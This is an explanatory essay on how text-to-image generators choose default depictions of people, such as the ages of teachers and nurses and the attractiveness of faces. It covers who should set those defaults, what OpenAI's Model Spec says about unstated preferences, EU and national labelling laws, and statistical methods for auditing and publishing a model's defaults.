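Taylor and colleagues doubt that companies have much incentive to change, since a company that admits its model suits only some purposes can no longer present it as the best. But some companies do advertise a speciality, such as Tencent, which designed its generator Hunyuan-DiT to handle Chinese visual elements better. Buyers can judge that claim more easily than a claim that its images are more beautiful.

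### A developer with a declared taste

Because people disagree about taste, Krea argues that a small team should choose a look and say so openly. A single art director can make consistent choices, and users who dislike them can go to another company. Specialised models also suit some customers well, such as an animation studio that wants every picture to follow its house style.

This argument is stronger for light and texture than for people. Users can see at a glance that one generator's pictures are grainier than another's, but they would need dozens of pictures of nurses from each to notice that one never shows anyone over 40. Few will switch companies over a pattern they haven't noticed. Developers would have to include ages and bodies in their declared tastes before users could choose between them on that basis.

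Companies with very large audiences have more reason for caution. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, written the week OpenAI launched 4o image generation, an OpenAI employee who works on model behaviour recommends humility about how much the company does not know and a readiness to adapt. The post defends a move away from blanket refusals and is not about how people look in ordinary pictures, but the same attitude would favour defaults that the company can correct quickly and users can easily override.

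### Asking the user

Almost everyone agrees that a generator should follow a user's harmless requests, but it is harder to decide how it should handle preferences they haven't stated.

Showing users four clearly different pictures and letting them continue from the closest one is quicker than asking about every detail their prompt leaves open. "A nurse at work" leaves at least nine attributes open, from the nurse's age to the lighting, and few people would answer nine questions before seeing a picture. Showing pictures also helps people who did not know what they wanted until they saw it.

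Newer products make it easier to avoid the default look. OpenAI has added sketches, templates and shared prompts to ChatGPT Images 2.5 to give users more control. A user who can't describe strip lighting could borrow someone else's wording. But popular templates may become new defaults, and OpenAI has to show some of them first, as the canteen in *Nudge* does with food.

Saved preferences mostly help people who make a lot of pictures. People who see a generated picture on a poster have no settings to change.

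### OpenAI's Model Spec on unstated preferences

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, includes rules for filling gaps in a request. The October 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025) ranks instructions by authority. OpenAI's own binding rules come first, then instructions from businesses that build on its models, then those from users, and finally guidelines, which context alone can override. For example, if a user asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate, the guideline against swearing no longer applies.

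OpenAI says it writes defaults down because a model cannot practically work out every answer from general principles on the spot, and because people need to be able to predict what it will do. When a request is ambiguous, the model should generally assume that the user's goals resemble those of "an average, reasonable human being", and it should avoid trivial questions. If the user's intent remains unclear, the model should give an answer that works for several readings or make a safe guess, while stating its assumptions and asking for clarification where appropriate.

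The October 29, 2026 edition leaves more to the model's judgment. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to handle situations their instructions do not address. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed most of the detailed style rules and wants style to depend more on users' preferences. The division of power is much the same. OpenAI sets the boundaries, businesses direct their applications within them, and users direct the work, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

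The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes OpenAI's warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". OpenAI's reason is that this replaces the person's judgment with the model's. Mowshowitz also reports that the model should cover several readings of an ambiguous request if it can, and use the information it has about the user without overgeneralising.

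A model that followed these rules would probably produce a sensible set of nurses. It would not ask nine questions. If the user had spent the conversation on a hospice in Leeds, it would place the nurse there. If the conversation gave no hint, it would vary the nurses and mention that it could change them. The 2025 edition's "average, reasonable" user is a less clear guide. A model could take this as a reason to give everyone the most popular nurse, but an average user might also be happy with any nurse who looks real.

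It is unclear how far the Spec applies to pictures. In the 2025 edition, OpenAI lists image generation as an example of a tool the model can call. The rules would then cover a language model that writes the prompt, but not the details the image model adds afterwards. The distinction is harder to draw for 4o image generation, which OpenAI built into the same model that handles text. When OpenAI (2025) released it, the company referred readers to the Spec for how it balances creative freedom against harm. But OpenAI's 2025 examples of why it needs defaults concern computer code and political debate, not the people in a picture.

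In the 2025 edition, OpenAI also promises not to let anyone use its models for "targeted or scaled exclusion". It probably has deliberate misuse in mind, since the promise appears beside others about manipulation and civic participation, though the phrase could also describe a default that leaves older people out of millions of pictures.

Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and do not teach a model what to do in difficult cases. "A nurse at work" would be a useful difficult example. OpenAI argues that a public target helps people tell whether a behaviour is a bug or a feature. If ChatGPT drew ten nurses and all were under 35, a published example would let an outsider tell which it was.

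### The business that deploys the model

A hospital that puts an image generator on its website knows its uniforms, patients and staff better than the model's developer does. OpenAI gives such businesses a lot of freedom and trusts that those with rules that are too restrictive will be less competitive in an open market.

Competition protects customers better than it protects other people who see the pictures. A clothing shop may sell more by showing slim models, even if the advert makes passers-by who have never shopped there feel worse. Customers may not be able to judge the shop's choice either, because, as OpenAI notes, users may not know that a business has given the model instructions.

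Some advertisers have limited their own use of AI images. In April 2024, Dove, a Unilever brand, promised never to use AI-generated people in place of real women in its adverts. It also published a guide to writing prompts that produce more varied pictures of women. The promise covers only Dove's own advertising. The guide could help people who read it, but it doesn't change the generators' defaults, so users have to work around them. Large advertisers could have a wider effect by making better defaults a condition of buying an image service.

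Developers can also set a minimum standard for every business that uses their models. OpenAI already has rules, mostly against serious harm, that neither businesses nor users can override. A similar rule could stop a model from sexualising a nurse when neither the business nor the user has asked for it.

### Public input and legal limits

Viewers and the people depicted have interests too, and a survey lets them express those interests in a way the market doesn't. OpenAI calls its work on public input "collective alignment". In 2025 it asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave, compared their answers with the Model Spec and changed some passages. OpenAI also uses feedback forms and public criticism, but its own staff give final approval to updates.

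The survey covered a chatbot's answers. A company or regulator could run a similar one on images by showing people sets of ten nurses, like those in the table, and asking which set a widely used program should produce.

The public can have narrow tastes too. A national average also hides disagreement within the country, which Taylor and colleagues note as a weakness of research based on value surveys. They warn that including more people from a marginalised group in training data can harm that group, for instance by making it easier to produce sexual images of women without their consent. A general survey would therefore need to be combined with separate consultation of the groups affected.

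Many people would also object to a government deciding what a typical nurse looks like. That objection is weaker if the law only rules out extremes. Israel passed such a law for advertising in 2012. It requires fashion models to have a recent medical certificate showing a body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) of at least 18.5. Advertisers can still hire anyone who meets that limit.

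A doctor cannot weigh or examine a generated person, so a limit for image generators would need a different test. A regulator could require that ordinary prompts almost never produce sexualised pictures, or that a generator draw a 60-year-old nurse when a user asks for one. Inspectors could check either requirement by running a list of prompts on the product as users see it.

Within such limits, different people could control different attributes. The developer could choose the lighting, the hospital could choose the uniform, and the user could choose anything they specify in the prompt. For the sex and age of people at work, requiring a minimum amount of variety seems better than following the majority, because the people left out are often not the ones writing the prompt.

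### Attractiveness has no census

Most of these rules are harder to apply to attractiveness. Employers record the age and sex of their staff, and people can state their own ethnicity, but no office records how many nurses are attractive. Alvero and colleagues treat attractiveness ratings from people and software as measures of particular standards rather than facts about a face.

A developer who wanted generated faces to be as attractive as real ones would therefore have to decide whose ratings to use. NVIDIA's Sana, for example, had a very large attractiveness gap on one scorer and almost none on another. Its developers would have to make the faces much plainer to close the gap on the first scorer, but would hardly have to change them to close it on the second.

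Even an "average" face can mean either a blend of many faces or a face that people rate as average in attractiveness. Langlois and Roggman (1990) used a computer to blend up to 32 photographs of students into one face, and raters found the blends more attractive than nearly all of the individual faces. Blending evens out the skin and removes asymmetries. A model that always drew a blend of all nurses' faces could therefore draw very attractive nurses. To draw faces that received average ratings, it would have to include crooked noses and tired eyes.

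Average ratings also depend on the reference population, since photographs from a staff directory and from a dating site would probably give different averages.

Equal shares make little sense for attractiveness. On a scale from 1 to 7, they would produce as many faces at each extreme as in the middle, unlike the people in any hospital. A quota would also require someone to label people as unattractive, which is more insulting than recording their age, and raters would often disagree about the labels.

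Developers could avoid the label by using photographs of real people instead of scores. They could pick nurses at random from staff lists, ask to photograph them at work, and use the pictures as a reference for the ages, builds, skin and teeth that the model should be able to draw by default. If tuning narrowed that range, they would know they had gone too far, without having to decide which nurses were beautiful. The main weakness is that nurses who dislike their appearance may be more likely to refuse, so the nurses photographed could be somewhat better-looking than the workforce.

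## How to measure a model's defaults and publish them

People can only argue usefully about a default if they know what it is. A developer that promises more varied teachers, for example, should be able to show how old the teachers in its pictures looked before and after the change. Outsiders should be able to repeat the measurement and get roughly the same result.

To measure a model's defaults, a team picks short prompts, generates many pictures from each, labels them, and compares the results with a stated reference population. The team repeats the process at the next release. Most of the difficulty lies in details that audits often leave out.

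### Prompts and settings

The prompts should be ones that people type. Developers already have them. Google DeepMind tests a new version of its image generator on popular uses of the earlier ones, according to the model card *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026). Outsiders can take users' prompts from public collections such as Pick-a-Pic.

An audit needs to try several wordings of each request, because GPT Image 1.5 drew mostly men for "a person" and mostly women for "someone". It also needs to report separate results for people pictured alone and people in groups. When OpenAI tested 4o image generation, 79% of the people pictured alone were men, compared with 56% of those in groups. Prompts such as "a kitchen" or "a street" would show what kinds of places a model draws by default, which portrait audits don't measure.

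The team should record the model version, the date, the resolution, the guidance scale, the starting noise and whether personalisation was on. Balestri used the versions available on January 28, 2026, at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, and left all other settings at the companies' defaults. Small omissions can make an audit hard to repeat. Wei and colleagues write in one place that all their experiments used the random seed 1024, and in another that they fixed no seed.

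They also replaced every picture in which their software found no face, until they had 1,000 for each prompt and model. The prompt for a fearful person lost the most pictures, because several models often drew people hiding behind their hands. In tests that go through a chatbot, a prompt can also fail to produce any picture. OpenAI found that some of its prompts never led ChatGPT to call DALL·E 3. A team should therefore report how many requests produced no usable picture, and why.

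### How many pictures are enough

For a single prompt, the usual 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of pictures with some trait and n is the number of pictures. With 400 pictures and a share of 50%, the margin is 4.9 percentage points either way. Halving it takes four times as many pictures. The margin for a difference between two releases, with 400 pictures each, is 6.9 points, so a fall from 50% to 45% could be chance.

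The formula doesn't work for traits that never appear. If none of n pictures shows a trait, its true share is probably below 3/n. Balestri's software classified nobody in 1,600 pictures from Google's model as Black or Asian, so if the software was right, each group's true share is probably below about 0.2%.

Measuring combinations of traits requires larger samples. Wei and colleagues divided their portraits into 24 combinations of sex, race and age. In the average model, 16 or 17 of these each made up less than 1% of the pictures. A sample of 400 pictures would, on average, contain fewer than four of any such group.

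Spreading the pictures over many prompts makes the margin wider than the formula suggests. Suppose a team draws 20 pictures for each of 20 occupations, and the model draws almost only men for some occupations and almost only women for others. After the first few pictures of a plumber, the rest add little. The number of independent pictures this amounts to is

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

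where m is the number of pictures per prompt and ρ runs from 0 (pictures from the same prompt are no more alike than others) to 1 (they all share the same value). If ρ is 0.5, the 400 pictures are worth only 38, and the margin grows from 5 points to 16. A team that wants to describe a model in general should therefore add prompts before it adds pictures.

Resampling whole prompts can give a realistic margin of error. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI peer review, uses the same method for scientific papers. The researchers resampled their 82 papers at random 10,000 times, recalculated the result each time, and took the range containing the middle 95% of the results.

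### Correcting the software's mistakes

A classifier can label thousands of faces in minutes, but its mistakes rarely cancel out. Suppose one calls 80% of a product's teachers young. When the team checks it against human labels, it recognises 90% of the young faces (its sensitivity) and 80% of the older ones (its specificity). The Rogan–Gladen formula, which comes from epidemiology, corrects the share:

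true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.8 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.6 / 0.7 = 86%

We can check the answer with 100 teachers, 86 of whom are young. The classifier labels about 77 of those 86 as young, plus about three of the 14 older ones, which makes 80.

Even very accurate classifiers need this correction. For *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023) had people label about 9,000 pictures from each of two face generators and about 2,000 from Stable Diffusion. A classifier with an average accuracy of about 97% still misstated one generator's share of women by 5% of its true value. A correction based on the same idea cut the error to 0.6%. Some earlier papers had reported fairness improvements smaller than the error Teo and colleagues measured.

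The correction also adds uncertainty. If the team measured the classifier's error rates on only 100 young and 100 older faces, the corrected 86% could be anywhere from about 76% to 95%. The formula's denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that does no better than chance. The formula magnifies small errors more as J gets closer to 0.

Reusing error rates for a different generator is risky. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied the same problem in language models that grade other models' answers. On biology questions, one grader had a J of 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. Using shared error rates for two models can rank the worse model higher, with high apparent confidence.

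The same could happen with pictures. Suppose two generators both draw young teachers 80% of the time, but the second smooths skin so much that the classifier recognises only half of its older faces as older. If we applied the first generator's error rates to the second, it would seem to draw young teachers 89% of the time. People should therefore label a sample from every generator and every release in the comparison.

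Wei and colleagues checked the classifier in a way that took less work. They asked the eight generators for faces of a stated sex, race and age, and treated the prompt as the correct label. But generators don't always follow such prompts. If one draws a 35-year-old when asked for an old woman, and the classifier labels the face correctly, this check counts that label as a mistake.

### Comparing the pictures with a population

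Now suppose the image model behind this product, without any prompt rewriting, draws teachers who are young in 80% of pictures, middle-aged in 18% and old in 2%. In the reference population, working teachers in some country, the shares are 35%, 40% and 25%. The Kullback–Leibler divergence puts the difference into one number:

divergence = Σ model share × ln(model share / reference share)

= 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.35) + 0.18 × ln(0.18/0.40) + 0.02 × ln(0.02/0.25) = 0.47 nats

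The larger the divergence, the fewer pictures it takes to tell the model's teachers from real ones by their ages. At 0.47 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), ten of the model's pictures would typically be about 100 times as likely to come from the model as from a random draw of real teachers.

The divergence depends on which distribution comes first. Wei and colleagues put the reference population first, which would give 0.66 nats here. That order makes the divergence infinite if a model never draws an old person, whereas putting the model's distribution first keeps it finite.

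They also report the total variation distance, which is easier to explain. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares, or (0.45 + 0.22 + 0.23) / 2 = 0.45. To match the reference, 45% of the pictures would have to show someone from a different age band. A team that publishes the plain shares lets readers calculate whichever measure they prefer.

The reference data may also be rough. Wei and colleagues took age and sex from United Nations tables, but no such table exists for race, so they assigned most countries to a single racial group and used census figures for mixed populations such as those of the United States and Canada. Their comparisons for age are therefore more reliable than those for race.

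Variety needs a separate measure. Normalised entropy is 0.51 for the model's teachers and 0.98 for real teachers. OpenAI also reports how many prompts produce more than one sex or race in 20 pictures. That measure is easy to understand but lenient. A model that draws a woman 5% of the time has a 64% chance of passing with 20 pictures, and would almost always pass with 100. For rooms and lighting, which have no obvious categories, a team could calculate the average distance between the pictures' embeddings and compare it with the same figure for photographs.

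For ratings such as attractiveness, the usual measure is Cohen's d, the formula behind the attractiveness gap that Alvero and colleagues report. The standard deviation in it pools those of the two groups:

pooled standard deviation = √[((n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²) / (n₁ + n₂ − 2)]

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of generated faces and photographs, and s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations. Suppose generated faces average 4.2 with a standard deviation of 0.8, and the same number of photographs average 3.1 with a standard deviation of 1.0. The pooled standard deviation is 0.91, so d is 1.1 / 0.91, or about 1.2. If the ratings follow bell curves, a randomly chosen generated face will be rated higher than a randomly chosen photograph about 80% of the time.

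The same lead of 1.1 points would give a d of 2.2 if both standard deviations were 0.5. A large d can therefore come from an unusually uniform set of photographs, so the averages and standard deviations should appear beside it.

The statistic d also does not measure how alike the faces are. In the audit by Alvero and colleagues, the variance in attractiveness scores across all generated faces was 1.5 times that of the photographs on SCUT and 2.8 times on MEBeauty. But those generated faces came from 27 generators and 14 demographic terms, so one generator could still draw nearly the same face every time for one prompt. A team should therefore measure the spread within each prompt.

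### What labels and ratings can tell us

A generated person has no sex, race or age beyond what viewers see, so labels can only record how people or software classify the person's face, and those classifications may differ. The labels are still useful because viewers react to how a person looks.

Race is the least reliable of the three. Wei and colleagues began with five categories but merged Indian, Latino and Middle Eastern faces into "Others" because their classifier often confused them. Nineteen human raters correctly identified White, Black and Asian faces 89% to 97% of the time, but they also often mixed up Indian, Latino and Middle Eastern faces. Anyone reporting a model's defaults should say that they cannot separate these groups, because if a model drew no Indian people at all, the "Others" category would hide it.

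Measuring skin tone avoids sorting people into categories, but Balestri points to experiments in which lighting, camera and background changed the apparent tone by more than one step on the ten-step Monk scale. Auditors could have several people label each picture and report how often those people disagree.

Attractiveness scorers mainly predict the tastes of the people whose ratings they were trained on. The SCUT scorer's predictions correlated at 0.92 with ratings by people in China for new faces from its own collection, but at 0.48 with the American raters' scores in the audit. Culture may not explain the whole drop, because many of the pictures the Americans saw were generated. Scorers can also be less accurate for one sex. The one Wei and colleagues used misclassified 22.7% of women's faces but only 9.3% of men's.

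Human raters are necessary, especially because software and people disagree about the newest generators. But Alvero and colleagues recruited only raters living in the United States, so their results can't show whether people in Lagos or Seoul would see the same gap. Researchers could test this by recruiting raters in several countries, mixing in photographs of local people, and reporting each country's results separately. If the gap were large in every country, it couldn't be explained as an American preference.

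Adding pictures reduces the margin of error more than adding raters. Suppose faces differ from each other by about 1 point on a 7-point scale, and individual raters differ by about 1.5 points over the same face. With 60 pictures and 20 raters per picture, the margin of error for the model's average is about 0.27 points. Doubling the raters barely changes it, while using 240 pictures with 20 raters per picture would halve it.

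### Finding the stage that caused a shift

A test of the finished product shows what users get, but not why. To look for the cause, the developer can run the same prompts on every saved version of the model (a checkpoint), and on the product with and without prompt rewriting. The table gives invented results for the teachers, assuming people label 400 pictures at each stage.

| What the team tests | Teachers who look young |
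|---|---|
| Training pictures whose captions give no age | 50% |
| Base model | 52% |
| After fine-tuning on selected pictures | 61% |
| After preference tuning | 80% |
| Finished product, with prompt rewriting | 86% |

Preference tuning had the largest effect here, and base training made no measurable difference. The team could confirm this by tuning the same base model again with a corrected reward score and changing nothing else. It should not assume that the rewriter always adds six points, because the same rewriter might add many more to a model that draws fewer young people.

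Starting every version from the same random noise makes small shifts easier to detect. Suppose 60 of 400 pictures change from an older teacher to a young one between two versions, and 20 change the other way. The share of young teachers rises by 10 points, with a margin of error of about 4 points, compared with nearly 7 if the versions had started from different noise. OpenAI already uses McNemar's test, which is designed for paired results like these, to compare how often ChatGPT Images 2.5 and its predecessor produce forbidden content. It could use the same test for the age or sex of the people pictured.

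Testing 100 prompts at four stages, from the base model to the product, takes 160,000 pictures if each prompt gets 400 pictures per stage. At five seconds per picture, one machine would generate them in about nine days. Human labelling would cost more, but people need to label only a sample.

Outsiders can do this only for models with published checkpoints, such as the Raw and Turbo versions of Krea 2. They should also avoid comparing a product with a bare model. Alvero and colleagues tested commercial systems as the companies had set them up, which may have included prompt rewriting, and ran open models with their standard settings. These different setups may explain part of the difference between the two groups.

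### What developers publish now

Developers of image generators could publish this information in model cards or datasheets. Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019 as short reports on what a model is for and how well it works for different groups of people. Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, which would cover who collected the data, how they chose it and whom it represents. Developers publish many documents with similar names, but few cover defaults.

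| Generator and date | Figures on people in ordinary pictures | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| 4o image generation, March 2025 | Sex, race and skin tone | Variety and forbidden content |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, February 2026 | None | Human preference scores |
| ChatGPT Images 2.0, April 2026 | None | Forbidden content |
| ChatGPT Images 2.5, September 2026 | None | Forbidden content |

OpenAI's 2025 document for 4o image generation is the best example of the four. It gives the method, the shares and two measures of variety. OpenAI said it wanted the model to show "a relevant range of possibilities" and not only the most common group, and that there was no single correct balance. But it set no target that an outsider could check.

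Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 3.1 Flash Image gives the model a score of 1,129 for visual quality, against 975 for GPT Image 1.5. The scores come from people comparing pictures side by side. Raters tend to favour pictures of attractive people, so some of that lead could come from better-looking faces, but the card has no figures to show whether it did. Its list of known limitations includes blurry small text and confusion between left and right, but nothing about how people look. It refers readers to the Gemini 3 Flash card for information on training data.

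OpenAI describes the training data for ChatGPT Images 2.5 in a single paragraph. It lists public internet data, data from partners, and material from users and human trainers. It mentions filters for quality, personal information and harmful content, but not what counts as quality or who decided. Some rating data has no documentation at all, such as the logo ratings behind LAION's aesthetic scorer.

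OpenAI tested ChatGPT Images 2.0 on more than 3,000 pictures made from prompts designed to break its rules, so the company has the tools to generate, label and count pictures on this scale.

### A one-page statement

A single page would be enough for most readers, with the full data in an appendix. The entries below are invented and continue the teacher example.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
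| Version and settings | Version 3.1 in the web app, November 2–5, 2026; default settings, personalisation off |
| Defaults measured | "A teacher in a classroom", 400 pictures: 86% look under 35 (margin 76–95%), against 35% of working teachers. Faces rated 0.9 points above photographs in Brazil, 1.2 in Germany and 1.0 in Ghana |
| Intended defaults | At least 40% of teachers over 35 by the next release; faces within 0.3 points of photographs in each country |
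| Raters and their instructions | Preference data from 1,200 people, 80% of them under 40, who answered "Which picture do you prefer?" |
| Filters | Removed pictures scoring below 5 on an aesthetic scorer trained on contest photographs; this cut the data by 60% |
| Rewriting rules | Full text of the hidden instructions; the rewriter adds an age to 70% of short prompts |
| Known gaps | No results for body size or disability; labels can't separate Indian, Latino and Middle Eastern faces |

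The field for intended defaults matters most, because it lets outsiders tell a mistake from a decision. Without it, a developer can claim that any result was intended. A developer with no target for an attribute should record that too.

The format seems to matter less than the content. *GLEaN* (2026) showed 291 American adults results for 40 prompts, either as a table or as composite portraits, each blended from more than 1,000 Stable Diffusion XL images. Both groups noticed the main patterns in sex and skin tone and reported understanding them about equally well. The portrait group took 56 seconds on average, and the table group took 83. But blending hides the variety among faces. It also smooths skin, so composites would be a poor way to report age or attractiveness.

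### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's guidelines count text-to-image models as general-purpose if they were trained with more than a certain amount of compute. In the Commission's template, developers list large public datasets, the web domains that supplied the most material, and any AI models that generated training data for them. Readers could learn from the summary that a generator was trained on another generator's pictures, but they couldn't learn what kind of person it draws by default when someone asks for a teacher.

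The Act also requires developers to keep technical documentation that the EU's AI Office can request. It covers what they designed the model to optimise for, how they selected the data, and how they checked the data for biases. This documentation comes much closer to the draft statement, but it isn't public, and most open-source models are exempt.

The Act's transparency rules concern whether a picture is artificial. Providers must mark generated pictures in a way that software can detect. OpenAI already does this for ChatGPT Images 2.5 with metadata and an invisible watermark. Anyone who publishes a deepfake, meaning a realistic fake that resembles existing people, places or events, must disclose that it is artificial. A picture of an invented teacher might not count as a deepfake.

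Norway and France regulate bodies in advertising more directly. Since July 2022, Norway has required advertisers to label pictures in which someone has altered a body's shape, size or skin, including in influencers' paid posts. This wording fits retouched photographs better than generated people, who have no original body to alter.

Since October 2017, France has required the words "Photographie retouchée" on commercial photographs of models with digitally slimmed or thickened figures. Its 2023 law on influencers added a label for altered faces and another, "Images virtuelles", for faces and figures made with AI. The AI label solves the problem with Norway's wording, but it covers only influencers' commercial content.

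Each of these labels applies to a single picture, so it can't show that a generator depicts nearly everyone as young. In experiments, labels on retouched photographs have also done little to protect viewers. None of the rules described here requires a developer to publish its model's defaults.

### Secrecy, gaming and false precision

Publishing a model's measured defaults would help competitors little, because any competitor with an account can generate 400 pictures of teachers and tally the results. Companies have more reason to object to disclosing their filters, rater instructions and rewriting rules. Even so, several teams have published their rater instructions, and users have extracted hidden prompts within weeks of a launch. A company could give exact filter thresholds to a regulator in confidence and publish only the kind of picture each filter removes.

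It is harder to prevent developers from gaming the test. A developer that knows the test prompts could add a rewriting rule for "a teacher in a classroom" and change nothing for other occupations. An outside auditor could keep half of the prompts secret and replace some at each release. If 40% of the people look over 35 on the public prompts but only 15% do on the secret ones, the developer has probably adjusted the results for the public prompts without changing the model's defaults more generally.

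A company could also meet an age target by drawing the same grey-haired man again and again. A target for variety among the older people would catch this, as would looking at the pictures.

The figures could also seem more certain than they are. "86% young" depends on where youth ends, who labelled the faces and which wording the team chose. Margins of error cover only part of this uncertainty, since they don't show how a different definition would change the result. The best safeguard is to publish the pictures with their prompts and settings. Anyone who disagrees with the labels could relabel them, and researchers with better classifiers could measure the same 400 teachers again years later.
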